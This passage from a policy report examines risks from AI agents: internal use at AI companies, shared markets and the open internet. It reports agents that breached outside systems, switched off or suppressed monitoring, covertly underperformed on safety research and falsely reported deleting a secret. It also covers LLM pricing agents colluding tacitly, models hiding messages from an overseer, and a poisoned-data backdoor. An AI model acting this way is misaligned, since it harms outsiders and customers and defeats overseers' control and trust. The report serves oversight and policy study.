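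Amodei's waiting period addresses both possibilities. It slows the loop and gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one, and he compares it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. He has asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The time will help only if the tests can find the flaw, and the Hacker-Opus result suggests they sometimes can't.

### The incidents of 2026

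The largest known incident took place in July, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July.

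Other cases became public over the following months. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure. Pistillo and colleagues also cite Reuters on Google, BBC News on Meta and on an Australian government website, the *New York Times* on American government websites, and *Fortune* on a German wiki.

| Developer | Setting | Scale | Outcome |
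|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity evaluation | About 700 agents | They entered Hugging Face's systems and exposed some credentials and datasets |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations | Three models, three organisations | The models breached all three, and a malicious software package ran on 15 systems |
| Google | Internal use | Three companies | Gemini hacked them |
| Meta | Internal use | One company | Meta's AI hacked it |
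| OpenAI | Internal use | Government websites in Australia and the United States | Agents got into the Australian site and interfered with American ones |
| OpenAI | Internal use | One German wiki | Agents used it as a message board |
| OpenAI | Training run | One agent | It reached an outside chatbot, and staff ended the run |

OpenAI's later disclosures concern its own safety work. A report it updated on 20 October describes agents that suppressed alerts from its monitoring or switched the monitoring off, some of which had started other agents without monitoring. Another, updated on 4 November, describes agents that covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. No outsider was harmed as Hugging Face was, but these cases are closer to the misalignment cycle than a break-in is, because they affect how a company would discover a problem.

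Judging by the disclosed damage, the year's incidents look more like deviations than bounded losses of control, the term Pistillo and colleagues use for them. The Hugging Face incident is harder to call a deviation, because people contain deviations easily and OpenAI did not discover who was behind the attack until a week after it ended.

A more reassuring interpretation is that the incidents resulted from configuration errors, which engineers know how to fix. Anthropic's models breached outsiders' systems during evaluations that staff had set up wrongly, and agents elsewhere got out through gaps in their restrictions. The agents could not have reached anyone without these errors, so the explanation is correct, though incomplete.

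But a gap that lets an agent attack strangers doesn't explain why the agent did so. In the UK AI Security Institute's follow-up to its own incident, Mythos 5 usually continued an attack even when it had evidence that the target was a real person. At this scale, a company also can't expect to configure every agent correctly. If only one in 10,000 of Anthropic's 30,000 agents had the wrong settings, three misconfigured agents would be running at any moment. A company therefore has to reduce both the number of gaps and the chance that an agent will exploit one.

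### How far AI is speeding up its own development

The faster agents improve their successors, the less time people have to find a flaw between one generation and the next. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this, which it reaches when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which its models improve. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

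Until the autumn, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. It still held that view in its August risk report, but in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

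METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, which allows for more than statistical error. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

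The estimate has several weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team had some disagreements about the results.

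METR's central figures fall slightly short of the threshold if only AI's contribution counts. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80% of the rise, AI alone raised it to 1.8. The estimates are so uncertain that the true figure could easily be above or below 2. A second METR paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

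Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this conclusion on what the company expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had probably not reached the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

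So Anthropic's earlier finding is no longer very reassuring. METR's finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training without people is more reassuring. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, stressed this point in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also accepted that the pace could increase further by default.

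### A gain in power that nobody sees

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues describe a second danger that would remain even if every agent followed instructions. A company could use its agents to develop better ones and move far ahead of its rivals without telling anyone. Governments and the public would then be unprepared for the company's abilities, which in the worst case could help it disrupt or overturn democratic institutions.

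Suppose one company is three months ahead of another and improves its models twice as fast. In a year it makes two years of progress at its rival's pace, while the rival makes one, so the lead grows from three months to 15. If the rival speeds up by the same amount, the lead stays at three months of progress. The danger therefore depends on whether the acceleration stays inside one company.

So far, internal use of AI doesn't seem to have put one company far ahead of the others. OpenAI also uses agents heavily in its research, and a Google manager said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. However, METR studied only Anthropic, and outsiders have no comparable figures for the other companies.

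Secrecy is a more immediate problem. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported METR's finding that Anthropic's public August report understated how much the company was accelerating. METR could tell because it had seen internal data. McCandlish defended the later redactions by saying that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Publishing them could indeed speed up the race that the assessment was meant to monitor. Regulators could see the details in confidence, but only if they had the power to request them.

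### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must cover risks from internal use, including a model getting round its developer's oversight. Developers must consider whether their safeguards are adequate before they use a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of their risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

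Delaney and colleagues describe the text of New York's RAISE Act as substantially identical. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws require a company to follow its own plan, but neither sets a minimum standard for the plan's contents.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of developing and using them, but doesn't state clearly whether that includes use inside the company. The accompanying code of practice does include internal use, and lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that developers must assess. Companies that sign the code must protect themselves against sabotage by models as well as by staff, and tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate others.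 Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the Act, but can choose another way of showing that they do.

The rules let companies choose most of what they disclose. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what a developer must reveal about its internal deployments. They would ask developers, for instance, how long agents run without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training process an expert reviews. In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended making companies report their levels of automation. Two bills introduced in Congress in July, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give federal officials emergency powers, but officials can't use them in time unless they know something has gone wrong.

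Amodei's proposed waiting period has critics on both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that it would put too much trust in the officials who enforce it, and that rules written around the largest developers would help them keep smaller ones out. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that its attempt to lead by example also encourages others to race.

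### What outside assessors could check

Most outside testers have worked with a model through the same kind of access a customer has. They can learn how the model responds to their prompts, but very little about what it can access inside the company or who monitors it there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent assessors inside the company, with access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

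The assessors would begin with three tasks. They would check whether monitoring covers the agents that matter and whether people act on its flags. They would try to bypass the limits on what agents can access. They would also test models for deception and similar behaviour throughout development, when a company may already rely on a model that outsiders have never seen.

Earlier visits were too limited to do all this. In March, METR had one person test Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR had much better access during its long visit to Anthropic in the autumn, but a planned check on how much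 computing power the company devotes to safety was dropped midway.

Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both promised to host embedded assessors. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want the arrangement to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details, but the assessors would control the rest of the text and state whether the removals affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved problems to the company's board, and eventually to a government body. Companies worry about leaks of trade secrets, damage to their reputation and demands on staff time, so the proposal includes vetting the assessors and limiting what they can take off site.

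The promises are voluntary, and an assessor who depends on a company's permission may hesitate to criticise it. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but it relies on developers for access to their models. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, although an annual audit could miss several generations of internal models.

Embedded assessors could also test the human reviewers, which no company has reported doing. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberate flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, among the agents' ordinary work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security uses a similar method, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto the screens that staff watch. The results would probably be too favourable, because people and AI models both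 behave differently when they suspect a test.

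## Agents of different organisations in a shared system

Many organisations may run agents under common rules in a marketplace, supply chain or payment network, an arrangement that Reid and colleagues call federated governance. Nobody in such a system can read all the agents' logs and switch them all off, as an AI company can with its own agents. A hospital, for example, can stop its own purchasing agent but not its suppliers' agents. The company that operates a marketplace may be able to suspend an agent from trading, but it sees only bids and messages unless the rules require members to share more.

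Parts of such systems already exist. Reid and colleagues cite retailers' pricing software that responds to competitors many times a day on Amazon's marketplace, and Tesla's Autobidder, which bids in the electricity market on behalf of a large battery in South Australia. In 2025 the payment network Swift ran a trial in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data.

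In these settings, harm can occur without any agent malfunctioning. Each agent may serve its own principal faithfully while their combined actions leave everyone worse off, or benefit the group at the expense of outsiders.

### Two suppliers at one port

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell gloves to the hospital and import them through the same port. Each has an agent that books unloading slots. An agent can book just the slots its company needs, or reserve extra ones in case a ship arrives early and cancel them later. Hammond and colleagues imagine a similar case in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide at the last minute.

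The table gives each company's daily profit in thousands of pounds, with Alder's first.

| | Birch books what it needs | Birch overbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Alder books what it needs | 10, 10 | 3, 15 |
| Alder overbooks | 15, 3 | 6, 6 |

If Birch's agent holds back, Alder earns 15 by overbooking and 10 by holding back. If Birch's agent overbooks, Alder earns 6 by overbooking and 3 by holding back. Alder therefore earns more by overbooking in either case, and the same is true for Birch. Both agents overbook, slots stand empty while ships wait, and each company earns 6 when it could have earned 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company could solve it by retraining only its own agent, because a company whose agent held back alone would earn only 3.

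Hammond and colleagues call an outcome "conflict" if the parties' goals partly differ and other choices would have left somebody better off and nobody worse off. The term covers a badly used port as well as wars and lawsuits, so it doesn't imply hostility.

Language models have failed at similar problems in simulations. Hammond and colleagues describe the GovSim experiments of 2024, in which Piatti and colleagues had groups of agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models are old now, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones, but a more capable agent has the same incentive to take too much. An organisation whose agents hold back loses out to those whose agents don't, which is why Reid and colleagues want the shared rules to set the limits.

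The port could charge for unused slots. Overbooking gains a company £5,000 a day if its rival holds back and £3,000 if its rival overbooks, so any charge above £5,000 a day would make holding back the better choice in both cases. Only the port can impose that charge on both companies.

### What makes conflict worse

Hammond and colleagues list seven factors that make failures between agents more likely. The ones that matter most for conflict are private information, commitments that others can't rely on, the threats that reliable commitments make possible, and fast feedback.

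Private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose a case of intravenous fluid costs a supplier £8. The supplier's agent doesn't know whether the hospital would pay up to £12 or only up to £9, and considers the two equally likely. If it asks for £12, it sells half the time and gains £4 on each sale, so it gains £2 on average. If it asks for £9, it always sells but gains only £1. It therefore asks for £12, and half the time the hospital goes without the fluid, even though both sides would have accepted £9.

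A more capable agent wouldn't remove this problem, because a hospital willing to pay £12 has an incentive to claim that its limit is £9. But a hospital whose limit really was £9 would gain from being able to prove it. Reid and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that let an agent prove a single fact, such as having sufficient funds, without revealing the account balance.

Alder and Birch cannot solve their problem by agreement because their commitments are weak. Each could promise to book only what it needs, but either would gain £5,000 a day by breaking the promise while the other kept it. An agent might also keep small promises until the stakes are high and then break a large one. Each company could leave a deposit with the port and lose it if its agent overbooked.

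Binding commitments can also make threats more effective. Suppose Alder threatens to stop supplying any hospital that buys from Birch. If a sales manager makes this threat, it may be a bluff, since carrying it out would lose Alder business. The threat becomes believable if Alder gives the decision to an agent that nobody at the company can override. Hammond and colleagues warn that companies may remove people from such decisions for this reason, and that two agents could then commit themselves to incompatible demands. A commitment based on false information would be equally hard to withdraw.

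Four other factors in the list apply well beyond conflict. Network effects let errors spread from one organisation to the next. In a small test by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5 rewrote news articles repeatedly, and the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Selection pressures favour the agents that earn most, even if they do so by bending the rules. Weak security lets one compromised agent infect others. A group of agents might also acquire goals or abilities that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues accept that this factor is speculative, and give no case study of it among advanced agents.

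### Speed and feedback in the flash crash

A feedback loop forms when agents respond to one another's actions. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. Sales lowered prices, and the lower prices prompted other programs to sell, in a loop too fast for people to follow. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances.

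Most of the loss was temporary. Trading halts are one way to limit such a loop. During a halt, the programs have no new prices to react to, and people have time to check whether the last price made sense. Hammond and colleagues cite the halt in the 2010 crash as a precedent for enforced pauses in interactions between AI agents. That halt depended on an exchange that handled every order and had the authority to stop trading. A halt also doesn't remove the cause, so the loop may start again when trading resumes.

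Two programs are enough to create a feedback loop. In 2011 a pair of simple pricing bots on Amazon responded to each other's prices until both had priced a biology textbook at $24 million. Nobody was harmed, because customers could decline to buy it. The outcome could be worse if the customers also used agents. Reid and colleagues imagine an energy retailer that lowers its price slightly, and a large share of households' shopping agents switch to it at once. The retailer raises its price to cope with the demand, the agents all move to the next cheapest retailer, and the cycle repeats. The agents do not need to communicate for this to happen, because they all react to the same prices in the same way. A compulsory delay between deciding to switch and switching would slow the cycle.

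### When cooperation does the harm

At the port, everyone would benefit if Alder and Birch cooperated, but when they sell gloves to the hospital, their cooperation could hurt the hospital. The same payoffs can apply in both situations. If the two suppliers keep prices high, each earns 10 a day. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 and its rival earns 3. If both compete, each earns 6 and the hospital gets cheap gloves.

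If they set prices only once, both would undercut. But they set prices every day, and a supplier that undercuts today can expect its rival to do the same tomorrow. Let D be the profit from undercutting, C the profit from colluding and N the profit from competing. Let δ be the weight a supplier gives to the next day's profit, so that £1 tomorrow is worth δ pounds today. Keeping the price high for ever is worth

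C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

Undercutting once, and then competing for ever, is worth

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ).

Keeping the price high pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second, which works out as

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

With D = 15, C = 10 and N = 6, the threshold is 5/9, or about 0.56. A supplier with a weight of 0.5 values staying in at 20 and undercutting at 21, so it undercuts. At 0.6 the values are 25 and 24, so it keeps the price high. The suppliers never have to exchange a message. Economists call this tacit collusion, unlike explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate.

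Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use this threshold to predict when pricing agents will collude. Both sellers have to meet it, since either can end the arrangement. They also work out what happens if a rival might not notice that it has been undercut. If it notices with probability r, the threshold becomes

(D − C) / (D − C + r(C − N)).

If Alder and Birch each notice only half the time, the threshold rises from 0.56 to 5/7, or about 0.71. Hiding competitors' prices from one another therefore makes collusion harder.

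The calculation also applies to the port, where the companies could learn to share slots because they meet there every day. This creates a difficulty for designers of shared systems, because long relationships, reliable promises and a clear view of what others are doing help agents avoid conflict but also help sellers keep prices up.

### The German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence is a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from 2017 onwards. The software adjusted prices using data such as past prices, competitors' behaviour and the weather. Hammond and colleagues, drawing on a 2020 version of the study, report that stations' margins rose after adoption by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Reid and colleagues put the increase at roughly 36% in markets with two or three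 competitors.

The size of the effect is thus uncertain, but Lee (2026) points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that margins in two-station markets rose after both stations had adopted the software and did not rise when only one had. This fits tacit collusion better than improved demand prediction, which should have helped a single adopter too. However, stations chose for themselves when to adopt, so other changes in those markets could have played a part. The programs were also much simpler than language models.

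### Experiments with language models that set prices

Earlier pricing algorithms often needed long training, during which competitors could exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how Fish and colleagues tested whether language models, which avoid these problems, would also collude. They had GPT-4 agents run two competing sellers in a simulated market for 300 rounds. They told the agents to pursue long-run profit and did not mention coordination. Prices soon rose above the competitive level. The exact wording of the instructions affected how far they rose, and the agents' written plans showed concern about avoiding price wars.

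Later experiments have tested whether this holds in more realistic markets, where sellers differ. Keppo and colleagues used an open DeepSeek model and told each agent to give future profit a weight of either 0.95 (patient) or zero (short-sighted). They ran each arrangement ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and a monopolist would have charged $1.92.

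| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two agents, only one with full data on its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

The results mostly move in the direction the theory predicts, but the agents don't follow the formula. A seller with a weight of zero should always undercut, so a market that contains one should have competitive prices, but prices were 10% above the competitive level.

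The table also seems to understate the mark-up for larger groups. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Lee, using the same model of demand, calculates a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers. The four patient agents charged about 23% more than that. The price still fell when the number of sellers rose from three to four.

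Lee built markets out of agents from different companies. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with little or no reasoning. He ran each of 11 combinations 20 times and measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured. Four Claude sellers captured 79% of it, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none, but their customers did not benefit, since prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

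Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini opened with high prices that others followed. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Claude and DeepSeek gained more from Gemini's high prices than Gemini did, because they charged slightly less and took its customers. A regulator that punished whoever raised prices first might therefore punish one of the sellers that profited least.

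The information an agent receives may matter more than the model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deploying pricing agents in a market where the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. In the first, each agent saw the full record of past prices, including its rival's, and set a price every round. In the second, each agent received only a summary of its own results and updated its pricing at intervals. The first kind of agent kept prices high when competing with its own kind, while the second moved towards the competitive level.

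Further tests suggested that the largest single influences were hiding the rival's price and replacing the full record with a summary. Bichler and colleagues ran each test only five times and the results varied widely, so the effect sizes are unreliable. Their direction agrees with the formula, in which a rival that can't detect undercutting can't punish it. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions would miss these effects, because they come from the data that the company connects to the agent.

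Researchers disagree about whether telling agents not to collude helps. Keppo and colleagues found that agents built on GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested pairs of firms that choose how much to sell. In earlier work with this setting, language models had divided the market, each leaving a product to the other. Lee reports that a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion in the 2026 tests, but outside enforcement did. The markets and models were different, so both findings may be right. Even if the instruction works, a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to include it.

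These experiments are all simulations, with no new competitors, investigators or customers who complain. Keppo and colleagues note that businesses started using language models for pricing too recently for public data to show the effect. Delta Air Lines, for example, has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. The experiments show that high prices can emerge without anyone asking for them, which is reason enough to watch for them in real markets.

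### What shared rules can do

Members of a shared system can agree to rules that none of them could impose alone. The table draws on the measures Reid and colleagues recommend.

| Rule | What it requires | Who must act | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Members test their agents together before trading, and agree what terms such as "deadline" mean | The operator provides the test environment; members submit their agents | An agent may change after the test |
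| Identity | Every agent has a link to an organisation that others can verify | The operator runs the identity system | A banned agent can return under a new name if identities don't last |
| Logs | Members sign records of what their agents did, in a form that investigators can join up | Members keep the records; the operator connects them | A signature commits a member to a record without proving that it is true |
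| Liability | A contract settles who decides disputes and how long a party has to cancel | Members and the operator | Disputes move at human speed |
| Halts | Delays slow trading, and unusual patterns trigger a pause | The operator | Agents may learn the trigger and stay just below it |

Reid and colleagues give an example of an unauthorised deal that several of these rules would help with. A company allows its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The seller's agent has done nothing wrong, and the company can't reverse the purchase alone. The company could have prevented this by making its agent check its authority again before committing. A cancellation period in the marketplace's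 rules would have let the manager cancel the purchase.

Rules against collusion have to be compulsory, because the organisations that would apply them are the ones that profit from high prices. The operator also has to look at the whole market. Reid and colleagues suggest monitoring for prices that move together and suspending the agents involved. But prices can move together without collusion. The price of gloves, for example, may rise everywhere when rubber becomes more expensive. The operator would therefore need to compare prices with costs before suspending any agents.

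Reading the agents' messages would catch explicit collusion but could miss information hidden in ordinary text. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model tried to pass secrets to another past an equally capable overseer. GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. Structured forms leave less room for hidden messages than free text, but agents could still signal through the size or timing of their bids.

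Investigators need a joint record of prices and bids, but the experiments suggest that sellers who can see their rivals' price histories find it easier to keep prices high. The operator should therefore have access to the joint record but not share it with competitors. Keppo and colleagues see their results on data access as supporting the reasoning behind the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. The case targeted information sharing between competitors.

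All of this assumes that the operator wants a competitive market. An operator that takes a percentage of every sale may earn more when prices are high. *Institutional AI* also cites research by Affonso on the possibility that a platform and its sellers each learn, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. In either case, a public regulator would have to do the checking and would need a right to see the operator's data.

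### Competition law and contracts

One could reasonably object that none of this needs new institutions. Companies remain responsible for what their software buys and sells, trading partners already settle disputes through contracts, and competition authorities already prosecute cartels. If Alder's and Birch's agents openly agreed on a price, investigators would have a familiar kind of case, with better records than usual.

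The objection is strong for broken agreements and explicit collusion. It is weaker for tacit collusion, because competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, and two agents that only watch each other's prices haven't made one. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for this reason, though customers pay the higher prices either way. Business people also follow one another's prices without an agreement, so this gap in the law existed before AI. Agents could widen it by making tacit collusion easy in markets where human managers would have found it hard to sustain.

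Contracts can fill some of the gap, because a marketplace can forbid conduct that the law allows. Its terms might let it suspend sellers whose prices stay far above their costs and move together, even if nobody can prove an agreement. But a contract protects the parties to it, and a failure may harm outsiders, such as patients at a hospital that can't get fluid. Existing law can deter companies and compensate people afterwards, but courts are far too slow to interrupt a loop that runs in minutes, so the power to stop agents in time has to exist inside the system where they trade.

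### From market failure to catastrophe

Neither expensive gloves nor the flash crash comes close to mass death or the collapse of major institutions. A failure between organisations would become catastrophic only if the agents controlled something people can't do without, many of them acted in the same way at once, and people had neither time to intervene nor another source of supply.

A run on medical supplies shows how the first steps could happen. Suppose 100 hospitals each order 100 cases of fluid a week, and suppliers have 12,000 cases available. After news of a factory fire, every hospital's agent sensibly orders 50% more. Total orders rise from 10,000 cases to 15,000, which is 3,000 more than suppliers have, although no hospital is using more fluid. The hospitals whose agents ordered first have too much, and the others have too little. The following week, every agent reacts to the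 increased orders as a sign of shortage.

Hammond and colleagues raise a similar possibility in banking, where assistants that constantly move their users' savings to the best account could drain a bank of deposits. As agents spread into energy and transport, failures could also pass from one operator to another. Nobody has yet documented a disaster of this kind involving advanced agents. Bank runs, feedback loops and overused resources all existed before AI, but the claim that agents will combine them on a catastrophic scale is a forecast.

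Health ministries, central banks and grid operators already have emergency powers, and a ministry that rationed fluid by telephone could end the run on it. Trading halts would be less useful here than on a stock exchange, because investors can usually wait an hour to sell a share, but patients still need fluid while the ordering system is down, and a power grid has to match supply and demand every second. In these systems a pause is safe only if people have another way to allocate supplies and have practised using it.

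## Agents on the open internet

On the open internet, an agent can deal with agents that belong to strangers. A marketplace operator can suspend a seller's agent or pause trading, but nobody has that authority over every agent that can send an email or read a web page.

### Personal agents, agent platforms and downloadable models

OpenClaw is free software that turns a language model of the user's choice into a personal agent. Reid and colleagues report that it appeared in January 2026 and quickly became the fastest-growing project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People have used it to check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems.

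*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent software OpenClaw works. OpenClaw keeps the agent's instructions, personality and memories in text files and feeds the main ones to the model at every turn. The agent can edit all these files, including its own instructions. Every 30 minutes, OpenClaw prompts the agent to check whether anything needs doing. If the owner installs OpenClaw on a personal computer, the agent can by default use every file and account on that machine.

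Moltbook, a social network for such agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there much as people do on Reddit. *Form Without Function* (2026), one of several studies of the site, cites a Reuters report that Meta bought it in March.

Publishing a model's weights is also a deployment choice. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw a faulty version. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the developer can't monitor or recall the copies. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

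Open weights benefit researchers, who can examine the model, and users, who can keep their data on their own machines and depend less on the developer. One of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, through its Chinese developer's online service. The agent's answers about Hong Kong politics kept breaking off with an "unknown error", which the team attributes to the service. Someone running the weights privately would avoid that interference, but not any bias that training had put into the model.

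A flaw in published weights is hard to remove. Reid and colleagues describe work by Boisvert and others in which tampering with a small part of a model's training data left a hidden flaw that survived later training and made the model leak confidential information more than 80% of the time. Everyone who builds on such a model inherits the flaw, and a corrected version helps only those who install it.

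### What an open setting takes away

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent searches the web during a shortage and finds an unknown seller's agent offering intravenous fluid. The hospital doesn't know who runs that agent or whether the fluid exists, and it can't settle either question by watching how the agent behaves. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a deceiver. Agents playing the deceiver won 70% of games, although the game is roughly even among competent people. In another experiment, one persuasive adversary lowered the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points.

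If the deal goes wrong, the hospital may not find anyone to hold responsible. On Moltbook, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88. Some agents may also keep running after their owners lose interest in them.

The hospital can't switch the seller's agent off either. The agent's owner could, and so could the company hosting it, if anyone can identify that company. If copies are running on several hosts in different countries, every host would have to act.

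Reid and colleagues see two ways for an organisation to take part despite this. It can restrict its agent so tightly that a hostile stranger has little to exploit, as with a shop's agent that only helps customers choose from a catalogue. This makes the agent less useful. Alternatively, it can run a more capable agent that deals only with others following the same voluntary standards, but this relies on shared services that are still largely immature.

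### What happens on Moltbook

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that Moltbook has over two million registered agents and describes it as the largest public society made up only of agents. The measurements are less dramatic than the view of some observers that its sudden growth was a sign that agents were about to "lift off".

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examined whether agents on Moltbook hold conversations in any ordinary sense. It concluded that they either superficially imitate human social media, without sustained exchange, or show a kind of social behaviour very unlike ours. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compared the site with well-studied human networks. Interactions grew with membership at a similar rate on both, but Moltbook's pattern of connections was extreme, with highly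 connected agents interacting mostly with poorly connected ones. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes.

It's also unclear how much of this the agents did by themselves. The security company Wiz found an exposed database that revealed millions of the site's access keys, and called Moltbook a network "any human can control" (cited in *Form Without Function*, 2026). Owners can also tell their agents what to post. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence about what agents would do if left alone, though it is good evidence that they will gather in large numbers with little supervision.

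### Two weeks of attacks on six agents

Shapira and colleagues studied far fewer agents in much more detail. They set up six with OpenClaw, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, email and chat accounts, and the ability to run programs. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them fail. The study describes eleven main cases, nearly all failures, and five in which the agents resisted the researchers' attempts.

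The agents often obeyed people who were not their owners. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another disclosed its fictional owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details. Someone posing as an agent's owner got it to delete its memory and instruction files. Two agents that had been told to respond to each other's messages were still doing so nine days later.

Some reports of success were false. When a researcher asked one agent to delete an email containing a secret, the agent disabled its own access to email and announced that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the message still in the mailbox, so relying on the agent's report would have left the secret exposed and the email program unusable.

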